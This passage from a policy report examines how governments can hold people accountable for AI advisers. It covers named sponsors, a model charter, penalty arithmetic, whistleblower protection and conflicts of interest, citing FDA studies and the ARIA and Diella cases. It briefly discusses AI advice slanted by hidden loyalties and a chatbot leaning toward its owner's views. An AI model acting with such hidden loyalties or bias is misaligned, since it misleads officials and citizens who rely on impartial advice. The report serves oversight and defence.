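Their principle works well for a single memo but less well for a slant that tips eight road contracts out of 400, because each of the 400 officials could honestly defend their own decision. Only someone who sees many recommendations can notice that they lean one way, so a ministry needs a sponsor who answers for the whole system as well as an official who answers for each decision. Two sponsors for the same system would be worse than one, because each could assume that the other was checking.

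A politician can order changes and be voted out, but has little time for system prompts and may benefit from the slant. An official has more time and usually less to gain, but may find it hard to refuse a minister. Britain has tried to strengthen the official's position. Each of its major government projects has a senior responsible owner, usually a civil servant, whose appointment letter sets out the job, the time it should take and the limits of their authority. Under guidance from 2014, these officials answer to parliamentary committees for how they carried out the project, while ministers still answer for the policy.

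The same division suits an AI adviser. The minister should answer for what the adviser is supposed to value, such as how it should weigh low cost against rural access. The sponsor should answer for whether the system follows that choice, and for telling the committee if the minister's instructions favour somebody in particular. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, similarly distinguishes political errors, in which nobody authorised a trade-off between values, from administrative ones, such as poor data or monitoring.

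It is better to keep the sponsor inside the advised body and place the accountability forum outside it, with its own access to the records. The minister would have no say over an outside sponsor's promotion, but that sponsor would learn about changes late and depend on insiders for documents, as regulators do.

Each large American federal agency has a chief AI officer, which is a partial model for an inside post. A White House memorandum of April 2025 kept these posts. It directs the officers to promote the use of AI as well as govern it, and lets them waive some minimum safeguards for high-impact uses if they record their reasons. The same person can therefore be responsible for spreading AI and for deciding when the safeguards are too burdensome. An agency with hundreds of AI uses also needs someone closer to each one. The chief AI officer could appoint and supervise the sponsors but could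 not adequately replace them.

### Blame without control

A serious objection to naming one person as sponsor is that a government may want a sponsor mainly so that it has someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had limited control over an automated system. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, the person in a moral crumple zone takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

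One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made mistakes, but Elish argues that blaming pilot error hides how the automation had shaped their task and skills.

The sponsor in the imaginary transport ministry is in a similar position. Someone could slant the advice at six points, and the sponsor controls only one of them, the choice of model. If a scandal broke, the ministry could dismiss the sponsor and keep everyone who controlled the advice.

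FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, an opinion piece by the lawyer Arthur Sidney, makes a related complaint about human reviewers who lack the information, expertise, time or support to challenge a system. Sidney wants someone to have the power to suspend the system and to accept responsibility when it fails. This power and responsibility should go together, and Fourie and colleagues likewise consider accountability possible only where people already control the tool and check its output.

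The opposite difficulty is that so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders can't fairly blame any of them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. In Santoro's AI version, an imaginary city lets one platform coordinate traffic, energy, policing and budgets. Investment drifts towards districts that already do well, and police patrols produce more recorded incidents, which attract more patrols. Nobody has made an obvious mistake, and no official can fully explain how the platform traded one goal against another. A reviewer who approves the platform's output is too late to influence its goals and data, which other people chose months earlier.

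Santoro's remedy is to spread responsibility for setting limits in advance among legislators, city leaders, agencies and purchasing staff. That is a sensible way to write the limits, but it could again make it hard to tell who is responsible when something goes wrong. One person still has to know who set each limit and whether the system stays within it.

The solution to both problems is to give the sponsor a power for every duty, and to name someone else for any duty where no such power is possible.

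| Entry point | Who controls it now | Power the sponsor needs | Who answers for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | Sponsor, with the purchasing office | To see every trial, and approve each new version | Purchasing office, for the range of suppliers |
| Training and fine-tuning | Developer, then contractor | To demand notice of changes, and refuse an update | Developer and contractor, for anything they hid |
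| System prompt | Head of the digital office | To approve every edit | Head of the digital office, for unapproved edits |
| Retrieved documents | Policy director | To add sources, and restore deleted ones | Policy director, for material withheld from the library |
| Wording of the question | Analyst | To read every question and answer | Analyst, and whoever ordered a loaded question |
| Selection for the minister | Policy director | To send the minister the full answer | Policy director, for the summary; minister, for ignoring the full answer |

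Some gaps will remain. A well-hidden secret loyalty, for example, may be impossible to find. A sponsor who ordered reasonable tests and reported the results should not lose their job for missing one, and the state should compensate anyone the advice harmed. That would cost taxpayers money, but punishing the sponsor would not have prevented the harm.

### A model charter

Fourie and colleagues set out principles, but a sponsor needs something more like a job contract. The transport ministry's charter might read as follows, with illustrative periods and amounts.

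1. **Appointment.** The minister appoints one named official as sponsor and gives them at least one working day a week for the task. The parliamentary transport committee chooses a stand-in from outside the sponsor's own team.
2. **Purpose.** The adviser compares ways of maintaining public roads. It does not rank named bidders or advise on contracts with its own developer. Any new use needs the sponsor's written consent and notice to the committee.
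3. **Inspection.** The sponsor may read every instruction, source, question and answer, including those that a contractor holds. The ministry signs no contract that prevents this.
4. **Change.** Nobody alters the system prompt, the document library or the model version without the sponsor's dated approval. A minister who wants a change asks for it in writing.
5. **Suspension.** The sponsor may suspend the adviser at once and must give written reasons within one working day. The national auditor may also suspend it. Only the auditor may restart it.
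6. **Search.** The sponsor must look for slants every three months, and before any decision worth more than €10 million.
7. **Reporting.** The sponsor reports every six months, and within two working days of finding a possible slant. The minister and the committee receive each report at the same time.
8. **Missing powers.** A sponsor who cannot use one of these powers tells the committee within five working days. From then on, whoever withheld the power answers for what follows.
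9. **Protection.** Nobody may punish a person who reports a possible slant in good faith, whether that person works for the ministry, a supplier or a losing bidder.
10. **Handover.** A departing sponsor signs a list of current versions, known faults and open complaints, and continues to answer for their own period. The successor has thirty days to dispute the list.

The charter takes the sponsor's stand-in from another team because of what happened at AKSHI, where the director and her deputy were put under house arrest together. If a sponsor's deputy automatically takes over, one investigation could leave nobody in charge of the adviser, or leave it to someone who helped hide the problem.

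A company or a minister might pressure the sponsor to use the suspension power against an adviser that keeps giving sound but inconvenient advice. The auditor's power to restart the adviser reduces that risk, and written reasons make a pretext easier to spot. The ministry must also be able to work without the adviser, as Fourie and colleagues recommend as part of control. That will be hard under Albania's new purchasing system, in which Diella is to draw on more than 40 public registers so that companies no longer have to collect documents. After a few years, officials might find it almost impossible to run a tender by hand.

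The sponsor reports to the minister and the committee at the same time because a minister who saw a report first could reward the sponsor for softening it. Reports should also describe specific searches and complaints, since general performance figures can look healthy while someone rigs the process. When Rama presented the new system, he pointed out that only 23% of Albanian contracts in 2025 had a single bidder, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. The figure is relevant to competition in general, but sham bids would lower it, and prosecutors in the AKSHI case allege that some companies took part in tenders only for show.

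The clause on missing powers is the charter's main defence against a moral crumple zone, but a lazy sponsor could abuse it by declaring that they lack access to the developer's training data, which will nearly always be true, and treating that as an excuse. The committee should therefore ask what the sponsor did to get access, and whether the system should stay in use without it.

### Penalties that deter

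A charter needs penalties, and some simple arithmetic shows how large they would have to be. Suppose an official could gain an amount G by arranging or hiding a slant. The chance that someone catches and punishes them is p, and the penalty costs them S. If they keep the gain even when caught, the scheme is worth G − pS to them on average. It stops being worthwhile when:

pS ≥ G

With G = €2 million, the penalty would have to be €40 million if p = 5%, but only €4 million if p = 50%.

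If the state confiscates the gain whenever it catches an official, the official keeps G only when not caught, which happens with probability 1 − p. The condition becomes pS ≥ (1 − p)G. This lowers the minimum penalty S by G, whatever the chance of detection.

| Chance of punishment (p) | Penalty needed if the official keeps the gain | Penalty needed if the state confiscates it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €40 million | €38 million |
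| 20% | €10 million | €8 million |
| 50% | €4 million | €2 million |
| 80% | €2.5 million | €0.5 million |

Confiscation adds little deterrence when officials are rarely caught, but much more when they usually are. A civil servant can't pay €40 million. Suppose that losing their future salary, pension and reputation and facing prison would be as bad for them as losing €1.5 million. Without confiscation, even certain punishment wouldn't deter a €2 million scheme. With confiscation, the chance of punishment must be at least G/(G + S), which is 2/(2 + 1.5), or 57%.

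That target is hard to reach, because someone has to notice the slant, prove who arranged it and then impose the penalty. If the chances of success at those three stages are 25%, 50% and 40%, only 5% of schemes end in punishment. Raising all three to 80% would increase that to 51%, which still isn't enough. The ministry would also have to reduce the sponsor's potential gain, for instance by not letting any single recommendation decide a very large contract. If a sponsor could make at most €1 million, a 40% chance of punishment would be enough.

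The calculation assumes that officials know the odds of being punished and weigh them accurately, which few people do. They respond to the risk they believe they are running, and a penalty that might arrive in five years probably worries them less than one that would arrive this year. Research on ordinary crime agrees with the table. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the evidence for deterrence is much more consistent for the certainty of punishment than for its severity. His evidence did not come from senior officials, who have more to lose and better lawyers, but it supports spending money on records and investigators before raising the maximum sentence.

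Heavy penalties can also backfire. If sponsors lose their careers whenever anyone finds a slant, they will avoid looking for one, and capable people will refuse the job. The penalty should depend on what the sponsor did about the slant. A sponsor who searched for a slant and reported it should suffer no loss, and perhaps deserves promotion. One who skipped the required searches should lose the post. Concealing a slant should end a sponsor's public career and, if the sponsor took something in return, lead to confiscation and prosecution.

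The developer's penalty should be calculated separately, because the developer may gain far more than the sponsor it influences. A company that expects an extra €20 million in sales, and has a 50% chance of being caught, needs to face a penalty of €40 million if it keeps the revenue. Large developers can pay that, so fines are more practical against them than against individuals. But the threat will be weak if the government has no other supplier, because a ministry that cannot operate without the company will hesitate to ban it from future contracts.

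### What to do when someone suspects capture

Suppose a losing bidder complains to the national auditor that the transport ministry's adviser has favoured one type of contractor since March. Nobody knows yet whether the sponsor is innocent, careless or part of the scheme. The order of the next steps matters because starting an investigation with blame gives people a reason to destroy evidence.

The auditor should first preserve the records by copying the system prompt and all its earlier versions, the document library, the questions, the full answers and the summaries that reached the minister. The developer must keep the exact model version available, since companies retire old models and a newer one may answer differently. Somebody other than the sponsor should make the copies, and the ministry should already have a duplicate stored where its own staff cannot edit it.

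Next, the auditor should suspend the adviser, at least for the affected kind of decision, without waiting to learn the cause. The ministry then returns to its older procedures, and the minister learns which recent recommendations are in doubt. Officials can decide on urgent repairs without the adviser and record that they did.

Reopening past decisions is the most expensive part. Suppose the adviser has made 240 recommendations since March, 90 of them compared private with public maintenance, and 30 of those 90 were close. A panel that hasn't seen the adviser's answers should begin with those 30, where a small slant could have changed the result. Honest people also disagree on close decisions, so some differences prove little. If the panel disagrees with the adviser on nine of the 30, the direction of the disagreements matters more than their number. If disagreements were equally likely to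 fall either way, the adviser would have favoured private contractors in all nine by chance only once in 512 times.

The remedy then depends on how far each contract has gone. The ministry can rerun a tender if nobody has signed. After signature, it might cancel and pay the winner's costs, especially if the winner knew nothing about the slant. Once a road is nearly finished, compensating the losing bidder makes more sense than digging it up. Reopening all 240 decisions would satisfy critics, but it could halt repairs for months and harm the people the procedure is meant to protect.

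The accountability forum should judge the sponsor only after that, and the sponsor should step aside on full pay in the meantime. The forum should establish whether the sponsor knew of the slant, whether the searches in the charter would have revealed it, how quickly the sponsor acted, and whether they had the power to do more. It should put the same questions to the head of the digital office, the policy director and the developer. If it questions only the sponsor, it will probably make the sponsor the crumple zone that Elish warned about.

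### People who speak up

The chance of punishment depends heavily on people reporting what they see. In the transport ministry, the analyst might notice that a summary dropped a warning, and a contractor's engineer might have written the line that caused the slant. Both could lose their jobs for reporting it. The European Union's 2019 directive on whistleblowers is a good starting point for protecting them. It covers public procurement and protects suppliers' staff as well as officials. If an employer dismisses someone who made a report, it must prove that the report wasn't the reason.

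Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a breach of the law. Instructing an AI adviser to "give extra weight to experience" may be legal, so an analyst who reports it can't be sure of protection. The charter therefore protects reports of any possible slant in the AI's advice, lawful or not. It can't override employment law, but it can give a dismissed analyst a written promise to show a judge.

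Losing bidders who complain need protection too. According to IntelliNews, Albanian prosecutors suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death in 2025 to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The investigation also reached a deputy director of the Tirana police, whom the authorities suspended. A company with reason to fear the people it would complain to needs a route to an investigator outside the ministry and, in the worst cases, outside the local police.

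Threats of this kind directly lower p in the deterrence formula. A government may calculate that its audits catch half of all schemes, but the people behind one scheme can frighten away the only witness who could have prompted an audit. The auditor should therefore be able to continue an inquiry after a complainant withdraws.

### When the sponsor runs the government

Superiors can usually dismiss a sponsor or stop their promotion, but Diella leaves open the hardest problem, which is how to hold a sponsor accountable when they have no superior. A decree makes Prime Minister Rama responsible for Diella. He also leads the Cabinet and, through his party's majority, has great influence over parliament. The Constitutional Court decided that the opposition's 39 members could not bring their case.

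Albania does have bodies that can act against senior politicians. A special anti-corruption court suspended a sitting deputy prime minister, and the suspension remained in force in February 2026 after the Constitutional Court declined to overturn it (Tirana Times, *Deputy Prime Minister Resuspended By Court Ruling*, 2026). The prime minister himself brought that case (Constitutional Court of Albania, *Decision no. 8, dated 06.02.2026*, 2026). But prosecutors still needed parliament to lift her immunity, so the ruling majority could protect a colleague from arrest. It would have even more reason to protect its leader.

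Criminal courts are also the wrong forum for most failures of sponsorship. A prime minister whose neglect let an adviser favour friendly companies might have committed no crime. Voters can punish neglect, but only every few years, when they are also voting on everything else.

The simplest solution is to bar heads of government and ministers from being sponsors. A senior official would hold the post, with the charter's powers and its right to report directly to parliament. The prime minister would still answer for the decisions, and for any written order to change the adviser. This would create a record of who asked for what, which a later government or court could use. The official would still not be fully independent, because prime ministers influence many careers.

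Parliament could also let a minority of its members start an inquiry. Albania's constitution already allows a fifth of members of parliament to bring some kinds of case before the Constitutional Court, although none of those kinds covered Diella. A law on AI advisers could give the same fraction the right to send in the auditor, obtain the preserved records and question the sponsor in public. An opposition would sometimes use that right to embarrass the government without good reason, but capping inquiries at one or two a year would limit this. An inquiry would also reflect well on an adviser with a clean record.

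These reforms depend on an opposition, an auditor or a court that the head of government doesn't control. In the UAE, where the systems' overseers report to the Cabinet that takes the advice, a charter could still prevent careless edits and make officials keep better records, but it could do very little about a slant that the country's rulers wanted.

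## Choosing sponsors without conflicts of interest

A sponsor who hopes to work for the developer may never act against slanted advice, even if a charter gives them every power needed to stop it. A conflict of interest exists when a private interest could influence how someone performs a public duty, whether or not it does. Because an honest person can have a conflict, rules on conflicts have to apply before anyone has done anything wrong.

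### Pressure on likely candidates

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts in early 2024 about how the AI industry tries to influence American policy. Experts named agenda-setting (steering what policymakers discuss) in 15 interviews, advocacy (such as lobbying and private dinners) in 13, and academic capture (influence over researchers through money, jobs and computing power) in ten. Academic capture matters most for recruiting sponsors, because a government that wants an expert from outside the industry will usually look in universities. One interviewee recalled being at a conference and asking a small group of people who were very critical of corporate influence how many had ever had ties to the AI company DeepMind, and a large share had.

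These numbers are counts of opinions. The interviewer showed people a list of channels and asked which mattered most. The team chose interviewees through expert lists and personal referrals, and excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Interviews are a good way to learn about dinners and job offers that leave no public record, but they can't show how often a dinner changes a decision. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy.

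*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to hyping a technology, and identifies 249 instances in 100 news articles. Ten were cases of the "revolving door", in which people move between government and the companies it oversees. In four of the ten, officials owned part of a company while in office.

The results depend heavily on which articles the team read. Twenty-five came from a collection that experts compiled because the articles concerned capture, and 75 were Reuters reports from around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. Two people coded each article separately, and before discussing their differences, they agreed completely on 21 articles and not at all on 35. The list is therefore more useful as a set of questions for a job candidate than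 as a measure of how common each mechanism is. Birhane and colleagues urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but their data can't establish that it is one, and they accept that they did not measure its extent.

Neither study looked at people who run AI advisers. Wei and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about whether the revolving door was already a serious problem in AI policy. Some expected it to become one because companies would compete to hire the people who wrote the first rules. A good sponsor would probably get similar offers, since few people outside the developer would know as much about how a ministry uses its product.

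### Matt Clifford's two jobs

A recent British case shows how a government handled this kind of conflict, although it did not involve the sponsor of an AI adviser. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research with public money, since July 2022. Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns* reports that in 2026 he took a full-time job at Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America, and that he planned to go on chairing ARIA. ARIA also held a commercial licence with Anthropic, so its chair would be working for one of its suppliers, as The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* pointed out.

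The science minister later set out the sequence in a letter to parliament (McDonald, 2026). Officials learned of Clifford's plan on 31 July and considered whether they could manage the conflict. In August they agreed safeguards with him. He would take no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and nobody would use what he learned at ARIA to the company's advantage.

The public heard about Matt Clifford's job at Anthropic on 2 September. Two days later Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the government that the overlap with his role as ARIA chair created a "clear conflict of interest". Clifford decided to resign from ARIA on 6 September. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) quoted his explanation that he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work.

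Nobody has alleged that he did anything improper. Anthropic said that ARIA's executives used outside lawyers and an "ethical wall" in commercial talks with the company, so that Clifford could not see the talks. That seems a reasonable way to protect decisions about the licence. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah raised wider doubts. Much of the research ARIA funds concerns or uses AI, so conflicts could arise in far more than the occasional contract. She asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from leaking, even by accident, since a person who leaves the room for one item still remembers what they heard during the others. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve, which McDonald's reply did not answer.

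Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. The terms for those two months were stricter than the August terms as McDonald had summarised them. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and it had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. Clifford also had to make sure his position did not help Anthropic's fundraising or public profile. But he had to recuse himself only where a decision might give Anthropic a "disproportionate benefit", so he could still take part in decisions that helped every AI company equally. The ban on partnerships also meant that if Anthropic had been the best partner for a project, ARIA would have had to wait or choose another.

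Officials knew about the job for nearly five weeks before the public did, and their arrangement lasted only a few days under public scrutiny. The Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) asked ministers to publish the assessment behind the arrangement and the criteria they had applied. McDonald's letter named the code of conduct that officials had followed and listed the safeguards, but did not include the assessment. If the department had published its reasoning in August, critics could have tested it before Clifford started work, and he might have had to choose between the jobs a month earlier.

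Recusal would work much worse for a sponsor than for the chair of an agency. ARIA's chair can miss one item on the agenda and still do most of the job. The sponsor in the imaginary transport ministry answers for a single system, and nearly everything they do affects its developer, including approving a new model version, ordering a search for slants and deciding whether to keep the adviser. If they stepped aside from all of that, they would have little left to do. A financial tie to the developer should therefore disqualify a candidate, and a sponsor who starts discussing a job there should hand over to the stand-in the same day. Recusal suits occasional conflicts, such as when a sponsor's sister works for one of the companies bidding to repair a road.

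### How ties affect votes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has produced unusually good data on advisers with conflicts of interest, because its committees of outside scientists vote in public on whether it should approve drugs. In this research, "sponsor" means the drug company seeking approval, not the human sponsors this report discusses.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) covers 221 meetings of 16 drug advisory committees between 2001 and 2004. At least one voting adviser disclosed a financial conflict at 73% of the meetings, but committee members recused themselves in only about 1% of their appearances. Excluding the conflicted votes would have made the result less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight and no different at four, but it would not have changed the majority's position at any meeting.

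Supporters of the FDA took this as proof that its conflict rules worked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*. The article reported that no result in the 221 meetings would have changed without the conflicted members. That overstates the finding, because only 76 of the meetings had a vote that the team could use. Lurie and colleagues also described a 2005 meeting, outside their study period, on three COX-2 inhibitor painkillers. Members who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for the other members. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

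*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed far more votes, 15,739 in all, cast by 1,379 members over 15 years. The odds of voting for the company under review were 1.49 times as high for members with financial ties only to that company as for members with no ties. They were 4.97 times as high for members who sat on that company's advisory board and no competitor's. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting for a drug, these figures would imply a chance of about 60% for a member with ties only to its maker and about 83% for a member who sat only on the maker's advisory board.

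Companies may invite scientists who already admire their drugs, so the ties did not necessarily cause the votes. The cause matters less in choosing a sponsor than in a bribery trial, because a candidate who sat on the developer's advisory board is a poor choice whether the position changed their views or the company picked them for views they already had.

Members with ties to both the drug's maker and its competitors showed no clear bias, so a professor who has advised four AI developers may be a safer choice than one who has advised only the one the ministry uses. But in Lurie and colleagues' smaller study, members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to vote for the drug than members without conflicts of interest. One explanation they considered is that any tie may signal a favourable attitude to the industry as a whole. The professor with four clients might judge fairly between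 developers and still be reluctant to tell a minister that the ministry would be better off without an AI adviser.

### When declaring a conflict makes advice worse

Most governments begin by asking people to declare their interests. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, that showed how this can backfire. Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar they saw briefly and from a distance, with advice from others who had inspected it closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. The advisers paid more for high estimates exaggerated more when their incentive was disclosed than when it stayed secret. The people they advised allowed for some bias, but not enough, so disclosure made their estimates worse.

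Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Advisers who have given a warning may feel free to pursue their own interest, and they may exaggerate if they expect the listener to discount their advice. For example, a road repair should cost €10 million, but a consultant with a secret tie to the contractor tells the minister that €12 million is fair, and the minister agrees to pay it. If the consultant had declared the tie, they might have said €14 million. A minister who then took off €1 million for bias would feel they had been careful, but would still pay €13 million.

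The students in the coin-guessing experiment had no reputations to protect and no staff to check the advice, so a real minister might do better. But a minister learns from a declaration only that advice may be biased, not how much to adjust for it. In the book-shopping experiment described earlier, labelling books as sponsored made little difference to what people chose.

From January 2002, the FDA required advisory committee members to disclose the type and value of their ties at meetings about particular drugs. At least 94% of disclosures soon complied, but Lurie and colleagues found little change in how many members had conflicts or recused themselves. The new rules did not require members to name the competitor they had ties to, and the share of disclosures that named one fell from 54% to 1%.

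Sponsors should still declare any conflicts before they are appointed, to someone who can refuse to appoint them. The transport ministry could have the national auditor check every candidate's declaration and send the minister a shortlist of those it has cleared. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that government reviews of conflicts were less rigorous for AI than for older industries, because ethics offices don't know what the various jobs at an AI company involve. The auditor would therefore need someone who can tell a paid red-teamer, who attacks a model to find its faults, from a paid promoter.

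### Matching the remedy to the tie

Sponsors who declare a conflict of interest or recuse themselves still have the conflict. Divestment and cooling-off periods are meant to remove it, and balanced membership is meant to offset it with opposing interests.

| Tool | Main weakness | Use in choosing a sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The person keeps the tie | Every candidate, before appointment |
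| Recusal | The person keeps their knowledge and their influence on colleagues | Occasional ties, such as a relative at one bidder |
| Divestment | It does nothing about friendships or hopes of a job | Any shares in the developer |
| Cooling-off period | It puts off good applicants | Moves from the developer to the post, and from the post to the developer |
| Balanced membership | It needs several seats, and members may have hidden backers | A panel that advises the sponsor |

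Divestment means selling whatever creates the conflict. In 2006 the FDA automatically excluded advisers who had more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their wealth, invested in an affected company. The percentage limit was useful because smaller sums matter more to people with less wealth. Under it, a $90,000 holding would exclude anyone worth less than $600,000. A sponsor's limit should be stricter, because a sponsor makes decisions about the same company every week. The limit could be zero for shares in the developer, with an exception for broad pension funds, which nearly everyone has. People who have worked for a private AI company often own shares that they can't easily sell, and they would have to wait until they had sold them to become sponsors.

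Officials who sell their shares may still hope for a job in the industry. Cédric O, a former French digital minister with a reputation as a critic of the technology industry, later became a shareholder in the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted it from some requirements. No check at the time of his appointment could have revealed a tie to Mistral, because the company did not yet exist. A cooling-off period, which bars a former official from certain jobs for a fixed time, is meant for such cases.

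A waiting period works partly because a developer can't safely put a corrupt promise in writing. Suppose a developer hints at a job that would pay a sponsor €200,000 a year above their present salary for five years, or €1 million in all. If the sponsor has to wait two years, and there is a 50% chance that the developer will have lost interest by then, the expected value of the job falls to €500,000. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, the wait makes a hidden payment less efficient. Honest sponsors also suffer from the wait, because they may lose touch with a field that changes every few months. The state could pay them €80,000 a year during the wait, and the total of €160,000 would be small compared with one slanted contract worth €10 million.

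Under balanced membership, a government accepts that experts have interests and tries to appoint people whose interests oppose each other. The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees of outsiders that advise the executive branch to have a fair balance of viewpoints. *AI in Criminal Justice* (Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues, 2026), a report by students at Stanford Law School, describes such committees as quick to create and fairly open to the public, but often short of staff and vulnerable to changes in political leadership. A single sponsor can't provide this balance, so the model is better suited to a panel that advises the sponsor than to the post itself.

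It is also hard to tell whom a member speaks for. FDA drug committees include a consumer representative by law and usually a patient representative. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 voting meetings held between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies. At 11%, the group received money from the maker of the drug under review. They did not test whether the money influenced anyone's vote, but they found that the FDA's disclosure form covers such relationships under "Other Involvements", a section that takes up about 2% of the form.

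A ministry that reserves a seat for a citizens' group should ask who funds the group, even if the group wants tighter rules on AI. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge grants from several foundations, including the European AI & Society Fund, and a panel member with similar backing should declare it too. Foundations don't sell AI systems, so they have less to gain from a particular contract, but they may have firm views about whether a ministry should use AI at all.

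Ties to politicians need the same treatment. FDA rules deal mainly with money from companies, so a minister's former campaign manager could pass them all. That person would be a bad sponsor for an AI adviser whose slant might help the minister. The declaration should cover political work, family relationships with ministers, and any promise of a future government post.

### Keeping the people who know most

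The objection that strict rules exclude the best-qualified people has some force. Lurie and colleagues mention that an FDA meeting on a diabetes drug's effects on the heart and blood vessels had no cardiologist, partly because the committee's only one had a conflict. The shortage of independent experts may be worse in AI. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues compared the field to nuclear energy in the 1950s, with few credible leaders who were independent of the industry and would not seek a job in it after leaving government.

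Lurie and colleagues replied that seven of the 16 FDA committees had kept their conflict rates at or below 20%, so largely unconflicted committees were possible. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that those committees had experts as good as the others did, or that AI has as many independent specialists as medicine.

Barring only people with ties to the company that built a ministry's AI adviser would leave more candidates than barring everyone with ties to the industry. Suppose 40 people could do the transport ministry's job, 28 of them have worked for or advised an AI company, and nine of those 28 have ties to the company that built the ministry's adviser. A ban on all industry ties would leave 12 candidates, while a ban on ties to that company would leave 31. The auditor could then look more closely at the 19 with ties to other AI companies, since a sponsor with shares in a competitor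 might be too eager to find fault.

The ministry also needs to specify what the sponsor must know. A former auditor who understands procurement well and has a few months' training on AI might notice more than someone who can train a language model but may not know how contractors rig road tenders. Astrachan and colleagues recommend pairing decision-makers who represent different interests with a permanent technical staff. A sponsor with two engineers would need to understand their findings well enough to question them, but would not have to do all the analysis.

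Experts with conflicts can contribute without holding the post. The developer's engineers know things about the model that nobody else does, and the sponsor should question them, preferably in public. The engineers should leave before the sponsor and the staff discuss what to do. The FDA could have handled its missing cardiologist this way, by letting the doctor explain the risks and answer questions but not vote.

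Companies sometimes offer to ease the shortage of technical staff in government by paying their salaries. Wei and colleagues heard of government roles that depended on outside money, and of industry-funded technical staff in Congress. These staff may be excellent, and one interviewee thought that companies sincerely wanted workable rules. A ministry should still refuse such funding for anyone who works on its AI adviser, because the staff who check a developer's product would depend on the industry for their salaries. The ministry could avoid this problem by paying the sponsor a better salary from its own budget, though that would cost more.

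### When the AI adviser has the conflict

A sponsor with no ties may still run an adviser whose maker has a stake in the decision. The model charter covers the simplest case by barring the transport ministry's adviser from advising on contracts with its own developer. Other cases are harder because AI companies own parts of one another. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, so if the ministry asks Claude to compare cloud services from Amazon and Microsoft, both bidders are investors in the adviser's maker. Switching to ChatGPT would not remove the conflict, because Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI. Using Google's Gemini would avoid these investor ties, but Google competes with both bidders in selling cloud services.

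The public can't easily rule out that one of these models would favour its maker's investors, even if none of them would. Grok has tended to look up Elon Musk's opinions, which shows that a model can be biased towards its owner without anyone having planned it. The ministry could use a model whose maker neither competes with the bidders nor has a financial tie to any of them, or have a panel of officials compare the bids by hand.

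Blockchain networks, whose members vote on shared rules and can delegate their votes, have begun to face a similar problem with AI. One proposed rule would ask delegates who use AI to consider recusing themselves from decisions about how the network governs such delegates. It would also make the whole chain of delegation visible. The recusal provision is weak because delegates with a conflict decide for themselves whether to step aside. Visibility is worth copying, though, because a ministry can't recognise a conflict if it doesn't know which company's model is inside a product it bought from another supplier.

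A person has to decide when a conflict of interest means the software should not be used. The sponsor could make that decision, and the auditor could check it, using a list of the developer's owners, major investors, large customers and open bids. The contract would require the developer to update the list. When the ministry faces a decision that affects a company on the list, it would send the question to another adviser or to its own staff, and tell the minister why.

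Switching models does not help when the decision affects every AI company. All large developers have an interest in rules on AI safety, the price of electricity for data centres and the amount that governments spend on chatbots. On these subjects, people should write the recommendations themselves. They could still use the AI adviser to translate documents or find old reports, but they shouldn't rely on its summaries, which might leave out objections. This will slow the work down, and ministries are already short of expertise in AI policy. Applying the same rule to every decision that slightly affects a developer would be excessive, since a company with thousands of employees has some interest in almost any tax or planning law.

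SKAI has a more unusual conflict of interest, because it votes on the board that oversees Kazakhtelecom, which owns the supercomputer SKAI runs on. A human director who depended on one of the fund's companies in this way would be expected to abstain when the board discussed that company. SKAI's operators could do the same by not counting its vote, leaving the decision to the seven human directors. To do this before every such vote, the fund would also have to name the person with the authority to switch off SKAI's vote.

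## What to publish about the adviser and its use

Outsiders could check whether SKAI's operators had withheld its vote on Kazakhtelecom only if the fund published how each director voted. But a ministry can't publish everything about its AI adviser, and officials are often most reluctant to release the information that would reveal most about capture.

### From the adviser's existence to the minister's decision

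The table runs roughly from the easiest disclosure to the most contested.

| What to publish | Capture it could reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| That the adviser exists, and its purpose | Use on decisions that nobody approved it for | A few hours of writing |
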